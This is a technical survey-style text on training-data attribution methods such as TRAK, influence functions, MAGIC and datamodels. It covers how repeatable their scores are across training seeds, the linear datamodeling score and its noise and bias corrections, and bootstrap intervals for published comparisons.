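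Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define influence as how easily an observer could tell from a model's behaviour whether it had trained on a given example. They use two harmful examples to show why average influence over training runs can mislead. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but someone who retrains once should remove the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

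For training that consists of many small steps, they show that the observer's problem approaches that of distinguishing two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart. The influence is then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where α and β are the observer's two error rates and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 2. Training noise thus enters the score directly: a shift of 0.2 in the output gives an influence of 2 if the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, but only 0.2 if it is 1.

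The f-INE algorithm uses a single training run because retraining hundreds of times to estimate μ would take too much compute. At many points in the run, it measures how closely the target's gradient matches the gradients of batches with and without the example, then calculates how well these two sets of values can be told apart. This relies on the substantial assumption that variation during one run can stand in for variation between runs.

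Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B three times with different seeds. For each training example, they divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the full dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models.

However, the ratio doesn't measure reliability, because it can change when the rankings don't. If an example's scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, adding 1 to every score in every run lowers its ratio from 1 to 0.09 without changing any ranking or correlation. The f-INE method tries many thresholds and keeps the largest value of μ in either direction, which may similarly push scores away from zero and lower the ratio. Panda and colleagues also compared which examples each method selected across data orders on MNIST, and f-INE was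 more consistent than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. That comparison is better evidence of repeatable rankings, but it comes from a much smaller model.

### Grouping scores by source

Another approach is to compare average scores for groups of training examples. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. They measured the average Spearman correlation between scores from different seeds and checkpoints, first for individual tasks and then for scores averaged by mechanism.

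| Scorer | Individual tasks | Grouped by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Random groups should not produce this gain, because summing scores over random subsets does not raise reliability. The gain suggests that tasks with the same mechanism have similar effects, while much of their noise is independent. Two runs may rely on different tasks that teach the same thing, and grouping hides that difference. Still, the gains are modest, and a rank correlation over a few mechanisms is a cruder measure than one over 5,000 tasks.

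Influence functions were the most repeatable method here but among the least repeatable in K and Søgaard's study, so repeatability has to be measured for each model and implementation. Bouadi and colleagues also mix seeds with checkpoints, and if some checkpoints come from the same run, these figures may be higher than they would be with seeds alone.

They treat reliability and agreement between methods as separate properties, because influence functions and TracIn can each rank the tasks consistently across seeds and still produce different rankings from each other. Noise alone would limit the correlation between the two methods to about 0.82, so a much lower correlation would reflect a real difference.

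### When the LDS changes from seed to seed

Counterfactual agreement also varies between repeats, and the scorer is only one cause. Deng and colleagues measured two causes separately for the methods in the dattri library, using a small network on MNIST and a larger one on photographs of cats and dogs. They first scored models trained with five different seeds against the same set of retrained models. Then they kept the scored model fixed and used five different sets of training subsets. The error bars on the LDS were small in both cases, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero.

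These error bars show the standard error of the mean over five repeats, so the standard deviation of a single repeat is √5 (about 2.2) times as large. A stable LDS across seeds doesn't imply stable attribution scores, since two runs can be equally accurate and still disagree.

Kreer and colleagues found much more variation. Their Bayesian influence function samples many models close to a trained checkpoint and measures how the losses on the training example and the target vary together. On CIFAR-10, they repeated the whole experiment, including scoring and retraining, five times with new seeds. Within each seed, the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and plain gradient products gave consistent LDS values, but they varied substantially from seed to seed.

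They suggest two explanations. Either the LDS does not reliably evaluate attribution methods, or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual training examples.

Shared noise is a simpler explanation for why the methods rise and fall together. Within a seed, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC scored the same checkpoint, and all the methods were tested against the same retrained models. An unrepresentative checkpoint or an unlucky set of retrained models would affect all of them. Vary and colleagues point out that each training run supplies the outputs for every target, so the noise is correlated across targets and averaging over the 10,000 test images would not remove it. Some agreement between the Bayesian method and EK-FAC would be expected even without shared noise, because the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the ordinary influence function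 with damping.

Shared noise alone does not explain why Kreer and colleagues found so much variation when Deng and colleagues found little. The retraining procedure may have contributed, because Kreer and colleagues trained the scored model for eight epochs (passes through the data) but the retrained models for only one, and brief training on a small subset may give noisy outputs. Their version of the LDS also correlates predictions with outputs across targets for each subset, instead of across subsets for each target, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

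A crossed design could separate the causes. With five checkpoints and five sets of retrained models, a researcher can compute the LDS for all 25 combinations without training more models, as long as every seed uses the same pool of training examples. If the LDS varies mainly with the retrained models, the measurement is noisy, and more retraining or a noise correction should help. If it varies mainly with the checkpoint, the scores describe something about that checkpoint that does not carry over to newly trained models, which would fit Kreer and colleagues' second explanation.

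Until then, the variation makes any single LDS value uncertain, but the methods can still be compared. Suppose EK-FAC's values over five seeds are 0.18, 0.30, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.22, and the Bayesian method's values on the same seeds are 0.17, 0.31, 0.23, 0.36 and 0.21. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.03. The average difference within a seed is 0.004, with a standard error of only 0.004, because the variation the methods share cancels. Separate error bars for each method would therefore understate the precision of the comparison.

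### Repeatable scorers that are wrong

A scorer can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. Fixing all the seeds gives a self-correlation of 1, and real methods can come close without fixed seeds. K and Søgaard added a small trigger pattern to some training images and changed their labels, then checked whether each method gave these images the highest influence on test images with the same trigger. Averaged over 20 models, representer point scores had a self-correlation of 0.943 on CoMNIST, but they failed to identify the altered images there. TracIn identified them, including in its step-by-step version, whose averaged scores had a lower self-correlation of 0.820.

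Nguyen and colleagues call Grad-Cos overconfident because its scores varied less than the effects measured by leave-one-out retraining. That alone is a weak objection, since a good estimate of the average effect should vary less than the noisy result of retraining once. Their comparison of averages is stronger evidence against Grad-Cos. On three-class MNIST with varying initialisation, no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. The averages for influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos did correlate with the effect of one additional training step, so these methods may have been consistently measuring a different quantity.

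Bouadi and colleagues found that representation similarity had a self-correlation of 0.70, high enough to suggest a real signal. But when they removed the 10% of tasks it ranked highest and retrained the model, its performance on real data improved slightly, whereas removing random tasks made performance slightly worse.

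## Predicting the outputs of retrained models

Because repeatable scores can still be wrong, researchers also test how well a scorer predicts the outputs of models retrained on different data. Datamodels reached correlations of 0.98 and above on CIFAR-10, while the best LDS that Park and colleagues list for TRAK's checkpoint variants on the same dataset is about 0.36. The two numbers are calculated differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better datamodels are.

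### Pooled correlations and per-target scores

Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels in two ways. In the first test, they drew new random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained 100 models on each half, and compared the models' average margins on 10,000 test images with the datamodels' predictions. The Pearson correlation was above 0.99. In the second, they removed chosen groups of training images and retrained 20 times per group. This test covered 300 test images and gave the pooled Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation was lower with only one retraining per group.

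The first result pools test images as well as subsets. An easy image has a large margin whichever half of the data the model is trained on, and each datamodel includes a fitted constant that captures this. Suppose average margins differ between images with a standard deviation of 3, while the margin on any one image varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.3. A predictor that returns each image's average margin plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a pooled correlation of 0.99, even though its predictions don't depend on the training subset. Datamodels do better than this, since the correlation was also clear for individual images, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much better.

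In the second test, subtracting the full-data margin removes this advantage, but the varying group sizes still raise the correlation. Many of the groups also contained the images with the most extreme datamodel weights. Removing these images changes the output much more than swapping one random half of the data for another, so training noise affects the correlation less.

Park and colleagues compute the LDS separately for each target, using subsets of equal size. A method therefore cannot raise its score by predicting that one image is easier than another or that large groups matter more than small ones.

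Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the difference can reverse a comparison between methods. They started from nearly exact influences for 500 CIFAR-10 targets, which take one pass back through the training run per target, and tried to approximate the whole table of influences with only 100 passes. Their algorithm MAGE minimises the total squared error over all the influences, while SPELL gives every target equal weight. The error column shows the overall size of the error relative to that of the influences, and the LDS is for removing 1% of the training data.

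| Method | Relative error over the whole table | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Full table | 0 | 0.91 |

MAGE recovers about 97% of the table's squared magnitude, but it predicts the outputs of retrained models less accurately than SPELL. Targets with large influences dominate the total error, and a method can reproduce their rows well while getting most of the others wrong.

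Similar LDS values also don't imply similar rankings. TRAK's LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, but the average within-target Spearman correlation between their scores was only 0.26 on CIFAR-10, even when TRAK used 100 models. Park and colleagues computed the correlation only over training images with a nonzero datamodel weight. For TracIn and influence functions, the correlation with datamodels was 0.00 and 0.03.

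### Choices that change an LDS

An LDS depends on the output that researchers record. Correctness is a poor choice because Ilyas and colleagues' models were either all right or all wrong on more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, which leaves no variation to predict on those images. To choose among other outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one subset and tested whether each output followed a normal distribution on each image. The margin passed, but the loss and the probability of the correct answer failed for almost every image.

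Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer. For a single model, this ranks subsets as the loss does, but the two rankings can differ after averaging over seeds. Suppose two models trained on subset 1 have log-odds of 0 and 8, and two trained on subset 2 both have 3. Subset 1 has the better average log-odds, 4 against 3, but a worse average loss, 0.35 against 0.05, because the loss heavily penalises the run with log-odds of 0.

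The size of the training subsets affects both what the test measures and how noisy it is. Ilyas and colleagues' image models were 93.0% accurate with all the data, 89.6% with half and 71.6% with a tenth, so a test on small subsets is partly a test on weaker models. Small subsets also reveal effects that large ones miss. If a model is trained on plenty of pictures of planes against blue sky, removing a few changes nothing, and their joint effect appears only when most of them are missing. Large subsets are needed to detect the effects of the three or four training examples that an unusual image depends on, because those few are often the only relevant images missing. In a simulated linear regression, datamodels fitted on small subsets were best at predicting the effects of common features, and those fitted on large subsets were best for rare ones.

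If effects are additive, the variance of the output across subsets is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the data removed. Removing half gives 0.25, and removing 1% gives 0.0099, about 25 times less. If the training noise stays the same, a researcher who removes 1% of the data and uses new seeds would need about 126 retrainings per subset to match the precision of five retrainings per subset with half the data removed. This is a good reason to use half-size subsets, even though few people plan to delete half their data.

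More subsets reduce random error, and Park and colleagues suggest that 100 to 500 models are enough in practice. If the total number of retrainings is fixed, using more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets. The usual choice of 100 subsets with five seeds each is one way to divide 500 retrainings.

The test subsets must also not be used to build the scorer. Ilyas and colleagues split their retrained models into three parts, for fitting the weights, choosing the regularisation, and testing. Methods that don't seem to fit anything need the same separation. TRAK's last step sets small scores to zero, and Park and colleagues choose the cut-off that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained models. Testing on those same models would give a higher LDS to a cut-off that happened to fit their noise.

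### Removing the highest-ranked examples

When a model is retrained on a random half of the data, any single example has little effect on the result. A more direct test of which data is behind one prediction is to remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and measure how much the output changes.

Ilyas and colleagues searched for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make retrained models misclassify a given test image. Using datamodels, they estimated that removing 40 training images was enough for 20% of test images, compared with over 600 using the best alternative method. Park and colleagues repeated the search with TRAK scores from 100 models, which worked about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models.

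This kind of test can contradict a benchmark based on plausible matches. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts, each labelled with the facts it expresses, and asked which texts had taught the model a given fact. BM25, a word-matching formula, ranked the texts labelled with that fact higher than TRAK did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 against 0.42. They then removed the texts each method selected and fine-tuned the model again.

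| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Labelled as expressing the fact | 12% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 10% |

The model may have learned some facts by combining several texts or by picking up a pattern in the wording. For example, a text about Bulgarians could help it produce the word "Korean". Whatever the reason, the labelled texts were not the ones that mattered most.

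Removal tests examine only the top of the ranking. They do not show whether a scorer scores the rest of the training set correctly or whether it can predict the effect of adding data.

### How much training noise lowers the score

A perfect scorer would not have an LDS of 1 under the usual protocol, because averaging five models leaves some training noise in the outputs. Vary and colleagues measured how much this matters. Let L be the noise-to-signal ratio for a target: the variance of the output between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of the expected output between subsets. With R seeds per subset,

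measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + L/R).

This is the attenuation formula with noise in only one of the two variables. The true correlation is what a researcher would get by averaging over unlimited seeds.

They trained 12,000 image networks (ResNet-9) on 300 subsets of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds per subset. They also fine-tuned 8,000 copies of the language model BERT on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and 8,000 copies of the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table's values come from applying the formula to the median L across targets.

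| Setting | Median L | Factor with 1 seed | Factor with 5 seeds | Factor with 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, a scorer with a true correlation of 0.60 would have a measured correlation of 0.29 with one seed and 0.46 with five. Using more subsets would not raise these values. The image networks start from random weights while the language models start from pretrained ones, which probably explains much of the difference in L.

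Raw LDS values from different settings are therefore hard to compare. Suppose a method has a five-seed LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on QNLI. Dividing by the factors gives 0.58 and 0.56, so the higher raw value on QNLI doesn't show that the method works better there.

### Correcting for the noise

The correction uses the variation between seeds to estimate how much of the output variance is noise, then subtracts that amount. It takes five steps for each target. The numbers come from the earlier toy case, with four subsets, two retrained models per subset, and scorer P's sums of 8, 3, 2 and −2.

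1. Average the outputs for each subset. The averages are 2.0, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.2.
2. Compute the variance between seeds within each subset, and average these variances over subsets. The four variances are 0.18, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02, so the noise variance is 0.075.
3. Compute the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets, which is 0.567, and subtract the noise variance divided by R. This leaves 0.567 − 0.075/2 = 0.529 as the estimated signal variance.
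4. Compute the covariance between the scorer's sums and the averaged outputs. This needs no correction because independent noise doesn't change it on average. Here it is 2.93.
5. Divide the covariance by the standard deviation of the sums, 4.11, and by the square root of the signal variance, 0.727.

Correction raises scorer P's Pearson correlation from 0.947 to 0.980 and scorer Q's from 0.984 to 1.018, which the algorithm caps at 1. If the estimated signal variance is zero or negative, the algorithm returns 0.

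Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise variance because step 2 pools all the subsets. The difference between one pair of models gives only a very rough estimate, but with 100 subsets the variance is estimated from 100 independent differences.

Vary and colleagues also derive how the error shrinks with the total number of retrainings, N. Without the correction, researchers need ever more seeds to reduce the attenuation, which leaves fewer subsets. Even with the best split between seeds and subsets, the bound on the error falls only as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many retrainings. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the bound falls as N^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds without it.

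To get a number comparable with published five-seed results, which still contain noise, a researcher can use step 3 to subtract only the difference between the noise left after averaging two seeds and the noise left after averaging five. In the toy case, this is (1/2 − 1/5) × 0.075 = 0.0225, and P's correlation becomes 0.967, an estimate of the five-seed value. Across the three datasets, this adjustment reproduced the standard five-seed LDS as accurately as real five-seed averaging, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings.

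The experiments use a floor of a quarter of the observed variance for the estimated signal variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. With two seeds, correlations for targets with L above 6 stay partly attenuated. This may affect a fair number of CIFAR-10 targets, whose median L is 3.43.

### Noise that changes which method wins

For a single target, every attribution method is evaluated against the same retrained outputs, so training noise multiplies all their expected correlations by the same factor. This makes the differences between methods smaller and harder to detect but does not change the order of the expected correlations.

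Averaging over targets can change the order of the scorers, because L differs between targets. Suppose the factor is 0.9 for one target and 0.4 for another. Scorer A has true correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, and scorer B has 0.6 and 0.3. A's true average is higher, 0.50 against 0.45. But the measured averages are 0.25 for A and 0.33 for B, because noise lowers the measured correlation more on the target where A does well. Correcting each target's correlation before averaging avoids this.

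Scorer noise can reverse the ranking of two methods even on a single target, because some methods are noisier than others. Let c be the variance of a scorer's noise across subsets divided by the variance of its signal. Averaging the scorer over E runs gives a correlation of about the noise-free value divided by √(1 + c/E). In the table, scorer A has a noise-free correlation of 0.60 and c = 3, while scorer B has a noise-free correlation of 0.50 and c = 0.25.

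| Runs averaged | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.50 |

B performs better than A with one or two runs, but A performs better with ten. Both results are valid because the ranking depends on the number of runs. B is the better choice for someone who can do only one run.

Vary and colleagues use this relationship to forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one. They first estimate c from the differences between runs. Subtracting one run's predictions from another's cancels the signal, and half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of a single run. They then multiply the small ensemble's correlation by √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)), where K and E are the numbers of runs in the small and large ensembles. For scorer A, whose correlation with two runs is 0.38, the forecast for ten runs is 0.38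 × √(2.5/1.3) = 0.53.

The forecasts based on two runs were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK with a single model per run on CIFAR-10, whose scores were so noisy that estimating c reliably took five runs. Such forecasts make it practical to compare methods at equal ensemble sizes, or at equal compute, without computing every ensemble.

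### Bias from using few subsets

Using too few subsets adds random error to an LDS, but it also lowers the expected value of Spearman's rho. The rank of a subset is a count of how many others it beats, so multiplying a subset's two ranks combines pairs of comparisons. When both comparisons involve the same other subset, they contribute to Kendall's tau instead of to rho. These cases make up a larger share when there are few subsets. With M subsets, the bias is

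3(tau − rho)/(M + 1),

where tau and rho are the values for unlimited subsets. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho, so the bias is usually towards zero. For Gaussian data with a rho of 0.50, tau is 0.346. The bias is then −0.092 with 4 subsets, −0.014 with 32, and −0.005 with 100.

A formula published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 removes the bias exactly when there are no ties:

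unbiased rho = ((M + 1) × sample rho − 3 × sample tau)/(M − 2).

In the toy case, P has a sample rho of 0.8 and a sample tau of 0.667 over four subsets, so its corrected value is (5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.667)/2 = 1. That equals Q's value, although P put two subsets in the wrong order. The corrected value is too crude to be useful for one target and four subsets. The correction helps with an LDS because averaging over thousands of targets removes much of the random error but none of the bias.

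On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues compared estimates from a few subsets with the ordinary LDS over all 300. With the correction, estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as those from 96 without it, and even 4 subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% of the LDS. However, they averaged the outputs over 40 retrainings per subset, so using 4 subsets still required training 160 models. A second experiment with five retrainings per subset showed similar gains.

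### Combining the corrections

The noise correction applies to Pearson's r, but the LDS uses Spearman's rho. To correct the LDS, Vary and colleagues convert the unbiased rho to a Pearson correlation with the Gaussian formula, multiply it by the ratio of corrected to uncorrected Pearson correlations, and convert the result back. For example, a rho of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds converts to a Pearson correlation of 0.416. Dividing by 0.77 to apply the correction gives 0.540, which converts back to a rho of 0.52.

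This relies on two assumptions, one of which is that all seeds are independent. The WikiText-2 experiment did not fully meet this condition because it used the same seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the output equally on all subsets, the shift cancels in the correlation, and Vary and colleagues remove it before estimating the noise. The subsets still share some randomness, which the error bounds do not account for.

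The other assumption is that predictions and outputs are close to jointly Gaussian. Averaging more seeds brought the outputs closer to Gaussian on CIFAR-10 but moved them further away on WikiText-2, perhaps because the noise had been hiding the irregular shape of the signal. The practical effect was small. In a separate check with single scorer runs, the conversion added an error of at most 0.004 on WikiText-2 and 0.0014 on the other two datasets. The error could be larger in a new setting, for instance if one training example has an effect large enough to split the outputs into two clusters. Computing the LDS with both coefficients is an easy partial check.

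The savings also depend on the goal. When L is small, as on QNLI, there is little attenuation to remove, and most of the error comes from using too few subsets. The factor of 2 to 5 for seeds and the factor of 3 for subsets come from separate experiments, so multiplying them would overstate the total saving.

### Fixing the randomness instead

*MAGIC* fixes all the randomness in training, so a perfect scorer could predict every output exactly. The method gives each training example an adjustable weight and differentiates the final output with respect to these weights, working backwards through every training step. Each example's score is the derivative with respect to its weight, and the sum of the removed examples' scores is the predicted change in output.

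When the researchers removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best existing method reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and the existing methods were no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS does not measure.

These scores cannot be compared directly with an LDS from the usual protocol, because fixing the seed makes the way this particular run responds to missing data part of what the scorer has to predict. Suppose half the variance in the fixed-seed outputs is specific to the run. A scorer that perfectly predicts the average over seeds would then have a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with those outputs. TRAK and EK-FAC may therefore do badly in this test partly because they are better suited to predicting averages. A perfect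 scorer for one seed could also do much worse on another. If the run-specific parts of the two runs' outputs were unrelated, its correlation with the second run's outputs would be 0.5.

MAGIC's scores therefore describe one particular model. Averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would also predict how newly trained models behave on average, but it requires repeating the calculation for every seed.

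The accuracy also depends on how much data is missing, because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full training set. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 300 retrained models per run, averaging over ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and over four runs of a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories.

| Setting | LDS with 1% removed | LDS with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
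| Children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

On CIFAR-10, the effects of removing training examples stop being additive fairly quickly as more are removed, while on the stories they remain almost perfectly additive. A MAGIC result from removing 1% of the training data is therefore weak evidence of the method's accuracy when 50% is removed, as in a standard LDS test.

For each target, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 target takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC, but the time grows in proportion to the number of targets. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC's attributions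 then leave out anything the model learned from the data during those steps.

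## Bootstrapped scores and bootstrap intervals

An LDS depends on which subsets were drawn and how the retrained models turned out, so many papers report an interval around it. Researchers often compute the interval with the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on samples drawn with replacement from the data. This estimates how much the LDS might vary without changing the attribution scores being evaluated. Researchers also use resampling to build scorers, by training several models on resampled training sets and averaging their scores, which does change the attribution scores.

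### Averaging over resampled training sets

A bootstrap resample is n random draws with replacement from n training examples. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for any large n, so a resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) gives the same figure. For CIFAR-10, a resample would include about 31,600 of the 50,000 training images, about 13,200 of them more than once.

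The main alternative to bootstrapping is to draw a smaller subset without replacement, such as a random half. *Stability via resampling* (2024) calls this subbagging. TRAK's ensembles use such subsets, so they are not strictly bootstrapped.

| | Bootstrap resample | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples in each | 63% | 50% |
| Share of the training set common to two of them | 40% | 25% |
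| Copies of one example | 0, 1, 2 or more | 0 or 1 |
| Average effect of deleting one of two duplicates | 2.2 | 3 |

Each value in the second row is the square of the value above it, a rule that *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) states for random subsets. The last row uses the earlier example, where including one or both duplicates adds 6 to the output, so deleting one lowers the output by 6 if the other is absent and has no effect otherwise. Among the resamples that contain the first duplicate, the second is missing from half of the random halves and from 37% of the bootstrap resamples, so the average effects are 3 and 2.2. The two kinds of ensemble give different scores to redundant data, and averaging over more models does not remove the difference.

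Park and colleagues chose random subsets partly because they expected such subsets to handle duplicates better. Bootstrap resampling also creates new duplicates. An example that appears three times has three times the weight in the training loss, so a score that estimates the effect of removing one copy has to be tripled to estimate the effect of removing all three.

### Scores for examples a model never saw

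A leave-one-out formula estimates what would change if one of a model's training examples were removed. If the example was not in the resample, the formula still produces a number, but it is an extrapolation.

A TRAK score can differ greatly between models that trained on the example being scored and models that did not. The score includes a factor of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the training example's correct answer. Suppose this probability is 0.99 for models that trained on the example and 0.80 for models that did not. The factor is then 0.01 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. If the rest of the score is similar in both groups, an average over models trained on random halves of the data gets about 95% of its value from models that never saw the example.

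Leaving out a model's scores for examples it didn't train on can mean that some examples get no score at all. With five bootstrapped models, about 340 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would be absent from every resample, and with five random halves, about 1,560 would be. Park and colleagues acknowledge that in principle a model's estimates apply only to the examples it trained on, but they got marginally better results by using each model's estimates for the whole training set. One likely reason is that each example's average then includes twice as many models.

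The order of the calculations matters more. TRAK averages the probability factor and the rest of the score separately over models, then multiplies the two averages. On the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10, this gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 when Park and colleagues multiplied within each model first. They chose to average first mainly for numerical stability. Averaging first may also help because multiplying first gives far more weight to the models that were not trained on an example, 20 times as much in the illustration, which wastes much of the information from the other models.

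Many resamples do not seem essential. TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.355 with 100 checkpoints from 100 separately trained models, and 0.329 when the 100 checkpoints came from only five models.

### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

An ensemble can average the scores themselves or the ranks that each model gives. In this invented case, three models score three training examples.

| Training example | Scores | Average score | Ranks | Average rank |
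|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1, 1 | 4.00 | 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| C | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

Averaging the scores puts A first because one model gives it a very high score, while averaging the ranks puts B first because two of the three models rank it first. For an LDS, averaging the scores is the natural choice, since the sum of the averaged scores over a subset equals the average of the models' separate predictions. Ranks discard the distances between scores, which those predictions depend on. Averaging ranks prevents one run with unusually large gradients from deciding the order, but rescaling each run's scores before averaging also prevents this and keeps the relative distances within each run. Two ensembles can have a lower rank correlation just because they average differently.

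Two scorers built on the same resamples also share noise, including which examples happened to be left out. If both scorers give higher scores to unseen examples, an image missing from eight of ten resamples will rank high on both lists whatever its real effect. Using different resamples for each scorer prevents this. Checking for the problem takes less compute, and can be done by correlating each scorer's averages with the number of resamples that contained each example. A clear correlation means that the random draw affected the ranking.

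Averaging over random halves of the training data has a theoretical guarantee. For a procedure whose output lies between 0 and 1, *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) shows that at most a share δ of the n training examples would each change the average by more than ε if removed, provided that δε² is at least 1/(4(n − 1)). With 50,000 examples, for instance, at most 1% would change the average by more than about 0.022. This is little help with attribution rankings, because if the largest score is 1, most scores differ by much less than 0.022. The guarantee also covers only stability, not accuracy.

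### Choosing what to resample

An LDS calculation uses targets, training subsets, retrained models and at least one run of the scorer. A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation from those that the researcher resamples.

| Unit resampled | Variation covered | Variation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Choice of targets | Choice of subsets; noise that targets share |
| Subsets, each with its retrained models | Choice of subsets; training noise in the outputs | Choice of targets; scorer noise |
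| Seeds within each subset | Training noise for these subsets | Choice of subsets and targets; scorer noise |
| Scorer runs | Scorer noise | Choice of subsets and targets; training noise |

Resampling subsets accounts for training noise because each subset has its own retrained models, provided that different subsets use different seeds. Resampling seeds within subsets is a poor substitute because it underestimates this noise when there are few seeds. In expectation, the bootstrap variance of the average over seeds is half the true variance with two seeds per subset and 80% of it with five.

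Even when there are many targets to resample, their scores are not independent, because they all share the same retrained models. Suppose two targets are pictures of similar dogs. Their actual outputs rise and fall together across subsets, and so do their predicted outputs, so an unlucky draw of subsets distorts both correlations in the same direction.

For a target with a correlation of 0.4 over 100 subsets, the standard error is about (1 − 0.4²)/√100, or 0.084. If the errors for T targets have an average correlation of c with one another, the standard error of the LDS is

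0.084 × √(1/T + c(1 − 1/T)).

With 2,000 targets and independent errors, the standard error is 0.002. With an assumed correlation c of 0.1 between the targets' errors, it is 0.027, about 14 times as large. Adding more targets would barely help, because the standard error would still be 0.027 with unlimited targets. Using 400 subsets instead of 100 would halve it.

The choice of targets matters more when there are few of them. Suppose the true correlations vary between targets with a standard deviation of 0.15. Sampling 2,000 targets at random adds a standard error of 0.003 to the mean correlation, while sampling 20 adds 0.034. With so few targets, a researcher who wants to generalise to new ones has to resample both targets and subsets.

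*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) gives a method for this. It draws random rows and, independently, random columns from a table, and keeps the cells where they meet. A target drawn twice and a subset drawn three times contribute six copies of their shared cell. For a simple average over 2,000 targets and 100 subsets, such as the mean squared prediction error, resampling cells one by one would capture only about 1/2,000 of the variance due to the choice of subsets. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that the same problem arises in tables with more than two dimensions, such as targets by subsets by scorer runs. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a result from 2000 that no resampling method is exactly right for such tables. Errors of that kind are far smaller than the error from resampling single cells.

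### Intervals in published comparisons

Park and colleagues report 95% bootstrap intervals for TRAK and say they reflect the random draw of the 100 subsets. On QNLI, the LDS is 0.416 ± 0.010 for TRAK and 0.344 ± 0.032 for datamodels. By the formula above, with the one-target error recalculated for each LDS, these widths correspond to error correlations of about 0.003 and 0.03. The illustration's value of 0.1 is therefore too high for this task. Even so, the standard error is nearly three times what independent errors would give for TRAK, and about eight times for datamodels.

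The intervals for images are surprisingly narrow. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's score is 0.271 ± 0.004, which is about the width expected if errors were independent across targets. On the cat and dog images it is 0.203 ± 0.003, whereas independent errors would give ± 0.004. Either the errors partly cancel across targets, or the calculation differed from the description. With 100 subsets, the LDS is also biased downward by about 0.003 on CIFAR-10. This bias is nearly as large as the interval's half-width, and resampling does not remove it.

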